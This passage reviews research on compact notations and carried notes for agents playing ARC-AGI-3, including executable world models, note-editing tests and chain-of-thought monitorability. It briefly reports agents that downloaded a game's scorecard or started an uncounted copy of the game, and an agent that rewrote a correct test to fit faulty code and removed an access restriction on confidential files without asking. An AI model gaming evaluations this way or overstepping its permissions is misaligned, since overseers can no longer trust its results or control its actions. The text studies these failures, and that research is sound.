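In *Sketch-of-Thought*, Aytes, Baek and Hwang (2025) wrote three compact styles themselves. One links concepts with arrows, as in `#Seoul → #South Korea → Won`. Another writes out variables and equations, and the third uses technical abbreviations, such as those doctors use. A small separate model, trained on 14,200 labelled questions, picks a style for each new question.

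Across seven models and 15 sets of questions, Sketch-of-Thought averaged 77.99% with 60 tokens, compared with 79.06% and 228 tokens for chain of thought. It achieved this 3.8-fold reduction in tokens without any search for languages. Chain-of-Draft averaged 74.38% with 55 tokens, which again suggests that a suitable style matters more than a strict word limit.

In Pei and colleagues' own comparison, CLSR was about 2 points more accurate than Sketch-of-Thought on average and used fewer tokens in 27 of 28 cases. That favours the invented languages, but CLSR also had the advantage of developing them on each benchmark's training questions and could use several rounds, while Sketch-of-Thought applied ready-made, human-designed styles in one pass. A fairer test would give those styles the same router and number of votes as CLSR.

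In *ORION*, Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a notation called Mentalese. The name comes from the hypothesis that people think in an internal symbolic language. Each step consists of an operation and an expression, such as `EQ: abs(180 - 5.5*w) = 110`, and English is forbidden. GPT-4.1 wrote solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems under these rules, and small models learned to imitate the solutions.

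The models then practised on problems with known answers. Under one scheme, the researchers rewarded them only for being correct. Under the other, a correct answer of length L earned

1 + 0.1 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct answers to the same problem. If three correct answers have 200, 400 and 600 tokens, they earn 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00. When only one attempt is correct, it earns 1 whatever its length, so a model doesn't lose out for writing a long solution when it has found no shorter one.

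These are simple averages over the six mathematics benchmarks in the study:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 37.5% | 5,794 |
| … rewarded for short correct answers, without Mentalese | 41.5% | 3,443 |
| … after imitating Mentalese | 13.2% | 158 |
| … then rewarded for correct answers | 36.8% | 435 |
| Agentica-24k | 48.7% | 4,678 |
| … after imitating Mentalese | 13.5% | 121 |
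| … then rewarded for short correct answers | 43.0% | 850 |

Imitating the notation made the models' answers very short but much less accurate. Tanmay and colleagues suggest that the models lost the ability to stop, recheck a step and try something else, which they had previously done with words such as "wait". Practice restored most of the accuracy but made answers longer. Afterwards, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B was almost as accurate as it had been originally, while using about one-thirteenth as many tokens.

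The comparison with Agentica-24k, a stronger version of the DeepSeek model, is less favourable. The trained version scored nearly 6 points lower than Agentica-24k. The paper's introduction instead compares the trained version with the original DeepSeek model, which makes Mentalese appear to improve accuracy.

The length limit during practice may explain much of the saving. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, models tended to drift back to long English reasoning, so the researchers lowered it to 1,000 or 2,000. The version without Mentalese practised with a limit of 8,000. Measuring how much the symbols contributed would require a run that gives ordinary English the same tight limit.

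### When a shorter answer takes more thought

A compact notation can also shorten the visible answer while leaving the total cost unchanged. In *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (October 2026), Huang asked models to produce interactive animations explaining subjects such as physics and algorithms. Each model wrote them either as an ordinary web page with code or in a compact animation language that Huang designed. The models learned this language from documentation and two examples in the prompt.

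The table gives the compact format's median as a ratio of the web page's, so values below 1 favour the compact format.

| Model | Visible answer | All generated tokens | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Every model wrote shorter answers in the compact format, but only Opus generated significantly fewer tokens in total, and none was significantly faster. Hidden reasoning limited the reduction in total tokens. Opus reasoned before 51 of its 60 compact animations but only 9 of its 60 web pages. Qwen3-14B reasoned about the same amount in both formats, but its reasoning was so long that halving the answer made little difference to the total.

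The compact format was also less reliable. After one chance to fix errors, Qwen3-14B produced valid animations in 33% of cases with the compact format, compared with 95% for web pages. The Claude models nearly always reached a valid result, but needed more repairs with the compact format, which made it more expensive for all three. Many errors came from models treating the language like JavaScript, which it resembled.

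When Huang switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, the compact format took 35% less time. But only 3% of the animations then passed all the tests, compared with 40% of the web pages.

Huang suggests that the Claude models reasoned more because the format was unfamiliar and because they had to plan the sequence of states before drawing anything. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, a notation that a model invents from signs it already knows may avoid the extra reasoning, which would remain if the cause is planning. The increase was largest for algorithms, where the model has to track a changing state step by step, as an agent does in a game.

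Deciding what to put in Astra's short notes may also take a lot of reasoning. Counting only the visible notes would leave out that reasoning.

### From prepared languages to notes in play

CLSR makes it more plausible that an agent can invent a workable shorthand, since even fairly small models can invent one and some larger models can use the result. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can keep that shorthand accurate over hundreds of actions, because models use each language to answer one question at a time with its legend in view, whereas Astra had to keep track of what its symbols meant itself.

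An agent could write its own legend without using much space. At about four characters per token, even a 2,000-token legend would take up roughly as much of the record as two plain-text ARC-AGI-3 frames. Under the Standard harness, the agent would have to copy the legend forward before truncation removed it, perhaps once every 40 turns.

The criterion for a good language would also have to change. CLSR favours notations that let a model reach a correct answer in few tokens, but in ARC-AGI-3 a longer note that prevents one failed move could be more useful than a very compact one. CLSR also relies on training questions with known answers to discard bad languages. An agent playing a new game has no such questions and may not discover until several levels later that its notation omitted something important.

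CLSR revises its languages between generations, but never while a model is working on a question. The other three studies also fix the notation before the task begins. To test revision during an episode, researchers could give one group of agents a fixed legend and let another group edit theirs, with the same game and note length for both. A later level would introduce an exception, such as a red tile that is safe when the player carries a key.

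The agents with an editable legend might record the exception sooner, but editing the legend can make older notes misleading, a risk that CLSR avoids. If an agent changes `red` from "always resets" to "resets without a key", its older notes still use `red` in the old sense. The agent would need to update those notes or mark when the meaning changed.

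## Notations that can be run as code

An agent that writes its notes as a program can check them against recorded frames by running the program. It can also use the program to plan its moves before making any in the game.

### A rule for a moving block

In this constructed example, a block slides along a corridor each time the player acts. The agent has seen it at columns 10, 13 and 16, and writes `blk +3/turn`. The same rule as a function is

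```
def step(x):
    return x + 3
```

Over the next two turns the block moves to column 19 and then back to 16. If the agent runs the function on each recorded position, it gets this:

| Turn | Predicted column | Recorded column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 22 | 16 |

The comparison fails at turn 4 and shows what the function got wrong. Suppose the agent now guesses that a wall at column 21 turned the block round. The new function needs the block's direction of travel, d, as well as its position:

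```
def step(x, d):
    if x + d > 20:
        d = -d
    return x + d, d
```

Starting from column 10 with d = 3, this gives 13, 16, 19 and 16, which matches the record. A rule that the block turns back after every three moves also matches it. The two rules agree on turns 5 and 6 and first differ on turn 7, when the wall rule predicts column 7 and the three-move rule predicts column 13. A rule can therefore match the record and still be wrong. If both rules are written as programs, the agent can work out in advance when their predictions will differ.

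The agent can also search for a plan by running a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on until one reaches the goal. With four direction keys, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves. A computer can try them all almost instantly, whereas in the game every move would count towards the score. The resulting plan may still fail in the game if the rule is wrong.

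The comparison with the record has to be strict. *ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) points out that when little changes between frames, scoring a prediction by its overlap with the true result can make a copy of the old frame look accurate. If an action changes 20 of the 4,096 cells in an ARC-AGI-3 frame, a program that always predicts no change gets 99.5% of the cells right, but it fails if every cell has to match.

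### Rodionov's agent of May 2026

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that works this way, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The agent starts each game with empty templates for the game's rules, the conversion between frames and the program's internal state, and a planner, and fills them in as it plays.

The agent has instructions to replay all its past attempts in the program after each rule change and to check the predicted frames. The software that controls the session also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The agent can pass a plan to an executor, which makes one move at a time in the real game and stops as soon as a frame differs from the prediction, so every plan also tests the rules.

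At high reasoning effort, the agent scored 41.29% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and completed 8 of them. With GPT-5.5, it scored 58.12% and completed 15. The model had tools, so these scores are not comparable with Standard harness scores. Rodionov had no access to the private games and developed the agent mostly on one public game, ls20.

Results varied widely between runs. The weaker model scored 100% on ft09 and 49.77% on wa30, compared with 57.80% and 9.11% for the stronger one. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong program and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. In the block example, that might mean adding exceptions to the three-move rule and never considering a wall.

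Letting an agent run code also gives it ways to avoid working out the game. In earlier, less secure versions of the setup, one agent apparently downloaded a scorecard or related material for the game it was playing. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Rodionov blocked these workarounds and discarded the affected results.

### Four versions of the agent

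The May agent combined several ideas, so its score could not show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them in July by building four simpler agents, each of which adds something to the one before:

- **Text only.** The agent keeps a written description of the game.
- **Executable.** It must also maintain a program that models the game and a planner, organised however it likes.
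- **Simplification.** It also receives scheduled prompts to simplify them.
- **Replay checking.** It also gets fixed templates and checking programs, and must reproduce every recorded frame exactly (apart from intermediate animation frames).

Each version played all 25 public games once at each setting. The table gives the average score, with token use in millions in brackets. Rodionov weights the tokens by price, so an ordinary input token counts as one-sixth of an output token and a cached input token as one-sixtieth.

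| Model and effort | Text only | Executable | Simplification | Replay checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% (81) | 33.5% (66) | 30.6% (127) | 39.2% (148) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7% (98) | 44.7% (104) | 53.1% (177) | 53.7% (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% (63) | 51.2% (54) | 58.4% (138) | 65.6% (205) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5% (68) | 69.7% (74) | 73.1% (163) | 74.8% (222) |
| Average | 51.5% (78) | 49.8% (74) | 53.8% (151) | 58.3% (195) |

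The model and its reasoning effort affected scores most. Every version scored higher with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, and higher at xhigh than at high effort. Requiring a program did not help on average, and with GPT-5.5 the text-only agent outscored the executable one at both effort levels. Rodionov thinks maintaining the program diverted effort from solving the game.

Replay checking came first in all four settings. If the four versions were equally good, the chance of replay checking coming first every time would be 1 in 256, so its advantage is probably real. The individual gaps are much less certain. Three of the larger ones are the 7.7-point loss from requiring a program (GPT-5.5, high), the 8.4-point gain from simplification (GPT-5.4, xhigh) and the 7.3-point gain from replay checking (GPT-5.5, high). Based on the game-by-game scores, these gaps have standard errors of 5 to 8 points,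 and each gap is less than 1.5 times its standard error.

Replay checking also used many tokens, and with GPT-5.5, letting the model think for longer improved the score more while using far fewer. Raising the text-only agent from high to xhigh effort improved its score by 13.7 points and used 8% more tokens. Adding the program, the simplification prompts and the checks at high effort improved it by only 6.8 points and more than tripled token use.

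This is the closest there is to a controlled comparison between written notes and runnable ones, but the text-only agent could still run Python and write throwaway scripts. It also continued the same conversation throughout a game, so its written description was not its only memory. The experiment therefore tests the effect of requiring the agent to maintain a program. The effect of having no code at all could be much larger.

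Replay checking was also added together with the templates and helper programs, so its separate effect is unknown. It did not prevent an agent from getting stuck. At GPT-5.5's xhigh setting, the version with replay checking scored 4.76% on one game, r11l, while the text-only agent scored 90.56%.

### Follow-ups with a stronger model

Rodionov first tried to help the replay-checking agent escape dead ends. When the agent had spent more than 50 further actions on a level and lost again, it received a prompt to look for overlooked evidence and form a new hypothesis. GPT-5.5's score at xhigh effort rose from 74.78% to 82.01%, but the new version also had a faster connection to the game, and there was only one run.

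He then ran the text-only and replay-checking agents with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Effort | Version | Score | Unfinished levels | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | Text only | 92.34% | 5 | 32 |
| xhigh | Replay checking | 98.97% | 0 | 91 |
| max | Text only | 95.97% | 0 | 31 |
| max | Replay checking | 98.77% | 0 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the text-only agent completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the total human baseline of 17,135. Rodionov concludes that Sol needed none of the three requirements to complete the public games efficiently at that setting. However, replay checking gave higher scores and let Sol finish every level at lower effort.

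The games were public before Sol came out, so it may have learned about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but Sol could still have recognised a game from its frames. Sol may also have written its own simulator or checks in the text-only condition. Rodionov has published the run files, so other researchers could count how often it did so.

### Whether shorter rules generalise better

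The simplification prompts rest on an old argument that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description. Peter Grünwald sets out a simple version in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (2004). Among the candidate hypotheses H, choose the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis H. L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data D using the hypothesis, which mostly means recording what the hypothesis fails to predict.

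In the moving block example, suppose the corridor also has a left wall and the agent has recorded 60 turns, during which the block reversed direction 10 times. Let each symbol or number in a description take 6 bits, enough to distinguish 64 possibilities. Every description needs the starting position, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

- **A list of positions.** This has no rule and needs 60 numbers, or 360 bits.
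- **"Keep going the same way."** As code this is `x += d`, where d is the last movement. Its three symbols cost 18 bits. Each of the 10 exceptions needs a turn number and a column, so the exceptions add 10 × 12 = 120 bits, for a total of 138.
- **"Turn round at the walls."** Adding `if x + d > 20 or x + d < 0: d = -d` makes 20 symbols in all, or 120 bits, with no exceptions.

The rule with walls gives a description 18 bits shorter. After only 12 turns and two exceptions, however, its description would have been longer, at 120 bits against 42. The principle selects a crude rule when there is little evidence, and a more detailed one only when the added detail shortens the total description. An agent may have to act long before it has enough evidence for the detailed rule, so it might sensibly keep the possible walls in mind even when the shortest description omits them.

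A counting argument explains why short rules should generalise. There are at most 2^L rules of length L bits. If a rule is wrong in at least 10% of situations, the probability that it fits n independent observations by luck is at most 0.9^n. The probability that any such bad rule fits them all is therefore at most

2^L × 0.9^n

With 200 observations, the bound is about 0.0002 for 18-bit rules. For 120-bit rules, it guarantees nothing until there are about 790 observations, because so many more rules might fit by chance.

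In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound for trained neural networks. On two image datasets, their measure of a network's description length had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse the network did on new images. But they note that researchers still dispute whether the preference for simple explanations applies to networks with enough capacity to memorise their training data.

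An agent's program for a game is much smaller than a neural network, so that dispute matters less here. A bigger problem is that the counting argument assumes new situations come from the same source as old ones. Later levels of ARC-AGI-3 introduce new mechanics, so a short rule that is exactly right for level 1 may fail on level 4. The argument also assumes independent observations, which consecutive turns of a game are not.

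Rodionov's experiment gives the argument only weak support. Simplification raised the score relative to the executable version by 3.4 to 8.4 points in three of four settings, and lowered it by 2.9 points in the fourth, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might harm an agent that does not yet have a stable model.

But the prompts didn't use a measure of length, and the paper doesn't report whether the programs became shorter. The prompts also told the agent to re-examine old frames and test new hypotheses. The simplification version used 1.7 to 2.6 times as many tokens as the executable one, so the extra review may have caused the gain. A fairer comparison would give other agents equally long prompts to check their programs without simplifying them. Rodionov also suggests testing simplification on text-only notes, which would be more relevant to a shorthand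 like Astra's.

### What agents build without instructions

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that agents often write such programs unprompted. Their harness logs every action and frame, along with the agent's summary of its plan, in a file the agent can search with code. The prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't ask for a model of the game.

In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulator and extended it when later levels added features such as switches. It used breadth-first search to find routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% for the same coding agent without the log. In s5i5, the game behind most of Astra's published shorthand, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script to replay the logged actions through its simulator, compared the results with the recorded frames and corrected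 a rule. The model devised this check itself, and it is essentially the same as Rodionov's replay check.

On all 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Rodionov's May agent scored 45.1% under the same limit but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Its prompt of about 600 lines gives detailed instructions for building a simulator, but these brought only a small benefit over giving the model a good log and letting it choose its own approach.

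Fox and colleagues also varied the tools GPT-5.5 could use on the log. It scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% with text search, 38.3% with Python as well, and 41.2% with tools for writing and editing files. The ability to run calculations on the log evidently mattered more than convenient ways to write new notes.

Deleting the agent's files after every call lowered its score only from 41.2% to 40.7% when it had the log, but from 24.0% to 19.9% when it didn't. So an agent's own notes and scripts seem to matter most when it has no complete record to consult. The log still contained the agent's earlier plans and analyses, though, so deleting the files did not remove everything it had written.

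ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG too. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with `maze_solver.py` to find routes. It added `combat_solver.py` when it needed rules for fighting, added `patrol_solver.py` to predict the patrols, and used `sync_state.py` to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize stresses that PRO-LONG results measure the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

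Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with a harness based on PRO-LONG. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The vendor compares this result with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%. Because the official run used the semi-private games and no tools, the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the harness.

NVIDIA, another vendor, says it designed its ARC-AGI-3 system around direct interaction with the games instead of an explicit program that models them. According to Strands Agents, that system scored 100% with Opus 5. If both claims are right, a top score on the public games doesn't require a harness built around such a program, although the model may still have written some code of its own.

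Smaller models may also do better when they can improvise. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), Tufa Labs found that the 27-billion-parameter model in its winning agent, The Duck, played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it wrote its own code. ARC Prize gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't identify the tools, so it is unclear whether the tools were badly suited to the games or distracted the model.

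Improvised code is most useful if the agent keeps it. Karten gives the agent Continual Harness a store of reusable Python routines and a separate memory for rules. Each rule has a confidence level from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). A rule like `red=reset`, seen once, would get a 4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent scored 20.54% on the public games, and 62% of its actions came from saved routines.

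Hermes, a comparison agent using the same model, scored 8.25%. It used 86% of its tool calls to run code but almost none to save it, and often rewrote similar scripts. Hermes completed 70 levels and Continual Harness completed 64, but Hermes took 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on average, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness. That gap is partly due to the stopping rules, because Continual Harness stopped trying a level after five times the human baseline and Hermes could continue for much longer. The higher limit can't explain Hermes's lower score, since extra actions could only have helped it finish more levels.

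## Reading the notes to learn what the agent understands

Notes written in shorthand can't be run as code, so a reader has to check them against the game to see whether they are right. ARC Prize did this in May 2026 for 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Both models played very badly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, so the review is mostly a study of how agents misunderstand a game.

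### ARC Prize's audit of 160 replays

ARC Prize first wrote a reference strategy for each game. It then had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy step by step. The coding agents looked for patterns across each model's games and then across the two models, and a person checked the findings.

The human check should catch failures that the coding agents imagined, but probably not ones they overlooked. ARC Prize says which type of failure was most common, but not how many replays showed each type. It has published its analysis package, so other researchers could count the replays for each type.

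Most often, a model found what an action did but not how to use it. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had found that ACTION3 turned the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed ACTION5 pour or dip paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored 0%. In cn04, it found the right interaction, rotating a piece and then placing it, at step 23. But it pursued the wrong goal of making whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following false signs of progress in the top row.

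Both models also mistook the games for ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 approached cd82 as a game about falling sand or spreading colours. It mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks.

In the remaining type of failure, a model won a level without learning how the game worked, then carried its mistake into the next level.

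According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 hardly compressed them at all. In ar25, the mirror game, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to ideas from other games, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In terms of description length, Opus 4.7 chose a short hypothesis but ignored the extra length needed to describe its exceptions, and GPT-5.5 never settled on a hypothesis.

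Part of this contrast may come from how ARC Prize obtained the text. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the default tests, so ARC Prize ran it in a special "analysis mode" meant to draw out more explicit descriptions of how it interpreted the game and what it might try next. Having to keep describing its interpretations may well lead a model to produce more of them. The official score also comes from the default setup, so readers can't see the reasoning from the run that was scored.

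### How a false rule won a level

The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. ARC Prize calls the second character "switchable", which suggests that a click instead passes control from one to the other.

If so, the two theories are easy to confuse. After a click on the second character, the keys move a character at the clicked position, whether the first one jumped there or the second one took over. The first character's old position should be empty after a teleport, but the character should still be there after a switch.

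Level 1 was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push things, but Opus 4.7's theory became "click each target to fill it", and the model never recovered.

A compact notation would not have prevented this. A hypothetical note such as `click(x,y): P→(x,y)` is short and precise, and it would look like knowledge next to a record of a won level. A reader could have caught the error by finding where the rule's predictions differ from a rival rule's, then checking the frame after the first click.

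The scores would have misled the reader too. Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on ka59 with a false rule, but only 0.15% on ar25, where, according to the audit, it had understood the mirrored movement by step 4. At step 227, on the second level, it discovered that the mirror line could move, but then adopted imaginary rules about punching holes and needing a flip.

According to ARC Prize's later comparison with Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 never put the mirror rule into words. This is hard to reconcile with the audit. The two accounts may be based on different runs, or two readers of the same text may have disagreed about what the model understood.

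### Five tests on one control map

Astra's control map for s5i5, which lists where to click for each operation, is simple enough to show how a reader could test a notation more strictly:

`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

Suppose again that Astra wants to lengthen mechanism 14 from 1 to 3, and that each click adds one unit.

The weakest test is to decode each symbol against the frame by looking for a control at each of the three points. Astra doesn't state the order of the coordinates, but probably only one order puts all three points on controls. If a point falls on empty background whichever order is used, the note or the decoding is wrong. If everything fits, the reader knows what the names refer to, but not yet whether `14+` lengthens anything. ARC Prize has published a decoding of this kind for four of Astra's fragments.

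To check the rule itself, the reader finds every click on (59,11) in the replay and compares the length of mechanism 14 before and after. If the mechanism grew every time, the rule fits the record. If one click did nothing because an object was in the way, the rule lacks a condition. If the same click also moved mechanism 9, the rule is true but incomplete. The number of clicks also matters, because a line based on a single click records only one observation. The audit applied this test to models' reasoning in general, and Rodionov's replay checks automate it for programs.

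A more demanding test is to predict the agent's next action from its notes alone. Given `14=1`, a target length of 3 and the control map, a reader should predict two clicks on (59,11). Someone guessing at random among the three listed controls would be right a third of the time, and would get at least 8 out of 10 clicks right about 0.3% of the time. That figure assumes independent clicks, but agents often repeat a click, so the reader should also have to do better than someone who always predicts the previous click again.

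If Astra often clicked somewhere other than where a reader of its notes predicted, something other than the notes would be guiding it. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, but hidden reasoning could produce both the note and the click without the click depending on the note. No published study seems to score predictions made from an agent's carried notes.

Editing the notes tests that dependence directly. A researcher could swap two of the coordinates in every copy of the line that is still in the record:

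`9−=(59,11), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(39,4)`

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits that should lead to a specific answer, known in advance, if the model relies on the edited step. This is more informative than checking whether performance falls, since almost any strange edit might confuse a model. Here the expected response is a click on (39,4).

If Astra clicks there, it is using the note. It will then see mechanism 9 shrink while mechanism 14 stays the same. An agent that understands the controls should notice the mismatch and correct the line, while one that is only following instructions may click again. The second click is therefore better evidence than the first of whether Astra understands the note. If Astra clicks on (59,11) despite the edit, it has either caught the error or kept the location somewhere else, and its visible reply may show which. Reordering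 the three entries without changing their meaning would show how much disruption comes from editing alone.

The last test is to give the notes to a fresh copy of the model, which receives the control map, the target and the current frame, but no history. If it lengthens mechanism 14 with two clicks, the notes contain what a player needs. If it tries every control first, either the notes are insufficient or it isn't relying on them. A second fresh copy should play without the notes, because the frame alone may reveal what the controls do.

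Success in this test is better evidence about the notes than about the agent that wrote them, since a fresh agent might bring understanding that the first one lacked. The software vendor Agno has tried something similar in ARC-AGI-3 by giving a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent the knowledge that GPT-5.6 had collected on the public games. Measuring the benefit would require comparing that run with a run of the same model without that knowledge.

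### Results of editing and removing notes

*Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published version of the editing test. Its agents answer difficult questions by searching the web, and keep a plan and a list of verified facts in a memory. When the conversation becomes too long, an agent can clear it and continue with only the question and this memory. The researchers took runs that had succeeded and altered entries in the memory by hand.

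When researchers changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the altered plan to the end without objection. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent established it, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. When they changed a fact from before a reset, the agent never recovered.

Zhu and colleagues describe these results as qualitative and give no rates, but the altered plans are fairly clear evidence that the agents acted on their notes. The results also show that the timing of an edit matters. Astra might notice a swapped coordinate by looking back at its first clicks on the controls if they were still in the record, but it could not do so after truncation.

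Zhu and colleagues call an error introduced after a reset "undetectable in principle". That is too strong for a game like s5i5, where clicking the wrong control has a visible result. A web agent could also repeat its search, and Zhu and colleagues suggest storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact to allow this.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) tests the effect of removing notes by comparing agents that have a note from an earlier task with agents that have none. In one coding task, a faulty fraud check flagged a transaction only when every warning signal was present. The agent rewrote a correct test to agree with the faulty code when it had any of six notes written by Claude Sonnet 5. It kept the test's expected values in all 12 sessions without a note.

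In another example, Opus 4.7 had written a note after deleting a scratch file. With that note in its memory, the agent behaved unsafely 10 times out of 10. In the printed example, it removed a step that restricted access to confidential case files, without asking first. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the effect is. But even a reader who understood every word of the note would probably not have predicted that the agent would later remove an access restriction.

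Removing notes can also have little effect because the same facts are available elsewhere, as when Fox and colleagues deleted GPT-5.5's files but left it a full log of the game. Deleting Astra's control map while earlier copies were still in the record would probably reveal just as little.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that task difficulty also affects how much a model's written reasoning influences its answer. An easy first level may therefore be a poor place to test notes, because the agent could choose the right action without them. The same paper cites a finding that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. An agent's notes can have similar gaps. If Astra chose a control because it resembled a button in a familiar game, the control map would not show that.

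### Whether the record fails before the agent does

A reader could use errors in the notes as a warning if they usually come before errors in play. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested this with simulated tasks in which a program tracks the true state at every step.

The researchers used three environments. In StatefulPuzzle, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In GraphNav, it finds its way through doors that may need keys or switches. In ToolDAG, it calls software tools in an order that gives each one the inputs it needs. They varied how many things the agent had to keep track of (5, 10, 20 or 40) and how strongly its actions depended on them (four levels). In the main experiment, they ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with at most 40 steps per run.

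On each step, the model used a structured record of the state to choose an action. A second call to the model updated the record after seeing the result. A third call judged whether the action was valid, but could not change it. The record is a form of notes carried from one step to the next, although the researchers chose its format.

Song and Cai compared the record with the true state and expressed their agreement as a number ρ. They say that the record has failed at the first step t where the average agreement over the last h steps is below one half:

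(ρ(t) + ρ(t−1) + … + ρ(t−h+1)) / h < 1/2

They compared this moment with the agent's first invalid action, such as trying to open a door without its key. The table covers runs that collapsed near the point where success dropped sharply. The last column gives the average agreement three, two and one steps before the first invalid action, and at the action itself.

| Environment and model | Runs | Record failed first | Same step | Action failed first | Agreement |
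|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 84% → 68% → 51% → 39% |
| StatefulPuzzle, GPT-4o mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% | 88% → 73% → 57% → 44% |
| GraphNav, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 81% → 66% → 52% → 41% |
| GraphNav, GPT-4o mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% | 86% → 72% → 58% → 46% |
| ToolDAG, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 79% → 63% → 49% → 37% |
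| ToolDAG, GPT-4o mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 84% → 69% → 54% → 42% |

The record failed first in 71% to 78% of these runs, by a median of two steps, and the action failed first in at most 3%. This is good evidence that such agents usually lose track of the situation before they attempt something impossible.

How early the record fails is less certain. If the median covers all the runs in the table, the record had failed by two steps before the invalid action in at least half of them. Yet average agreement at that point was still 63% to 73%. Both can be true if some records were badly wrong while others were nearly perfect, or if some failed earlier and partly recovered.

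The table includes only runs that collapsed, so it also can't show how often a poor record is a false alarm. Someone monitoring an agent would need to know how many runs with a poor record went on to succeed.

Song and Cai compare the fall in success to water boiling. In StatefulPuzzle, Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. A finer scan put its limit at about 14. The limit was 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai claim in their abstract that stronger models reach the limit later, but GPT-4o mini had a higher limit than the larger GPT-4o. They chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests partly because success had dropped steeply in a pilot, so the sharpness of the fall is less surprising than it seems.

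In ARC-AGI-3, a reader can make some of the same comparisons by hand, such as checking Astra's recorded lengths against each new frame. Rules are harder to check this way. Opus 4.7 could have recorded every position in ka59 correctly and still believed that clicks teleported the character.

### Readable text and useful text

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two qualities of models' written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each quality from 0 to 4 on difficult problems that the models had solved. Converted to percentages, average scores for five models were between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage.

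Emmons and colleagues grade coverage separately from legibility, and Astra's shorthand shows why this is necessary. A person seeing `L8: hub q2 (8↓)` without an explanation would probably give it a low grade for legibility, but its coverage could still be perfect if the decoded notes contained every step.

They don't claim to measure faithfulness, which would require an independent account of the model's internal computation. Their figures also describe ordinary reasoning by 2025 models and so may not apply to compressed notes from a game.

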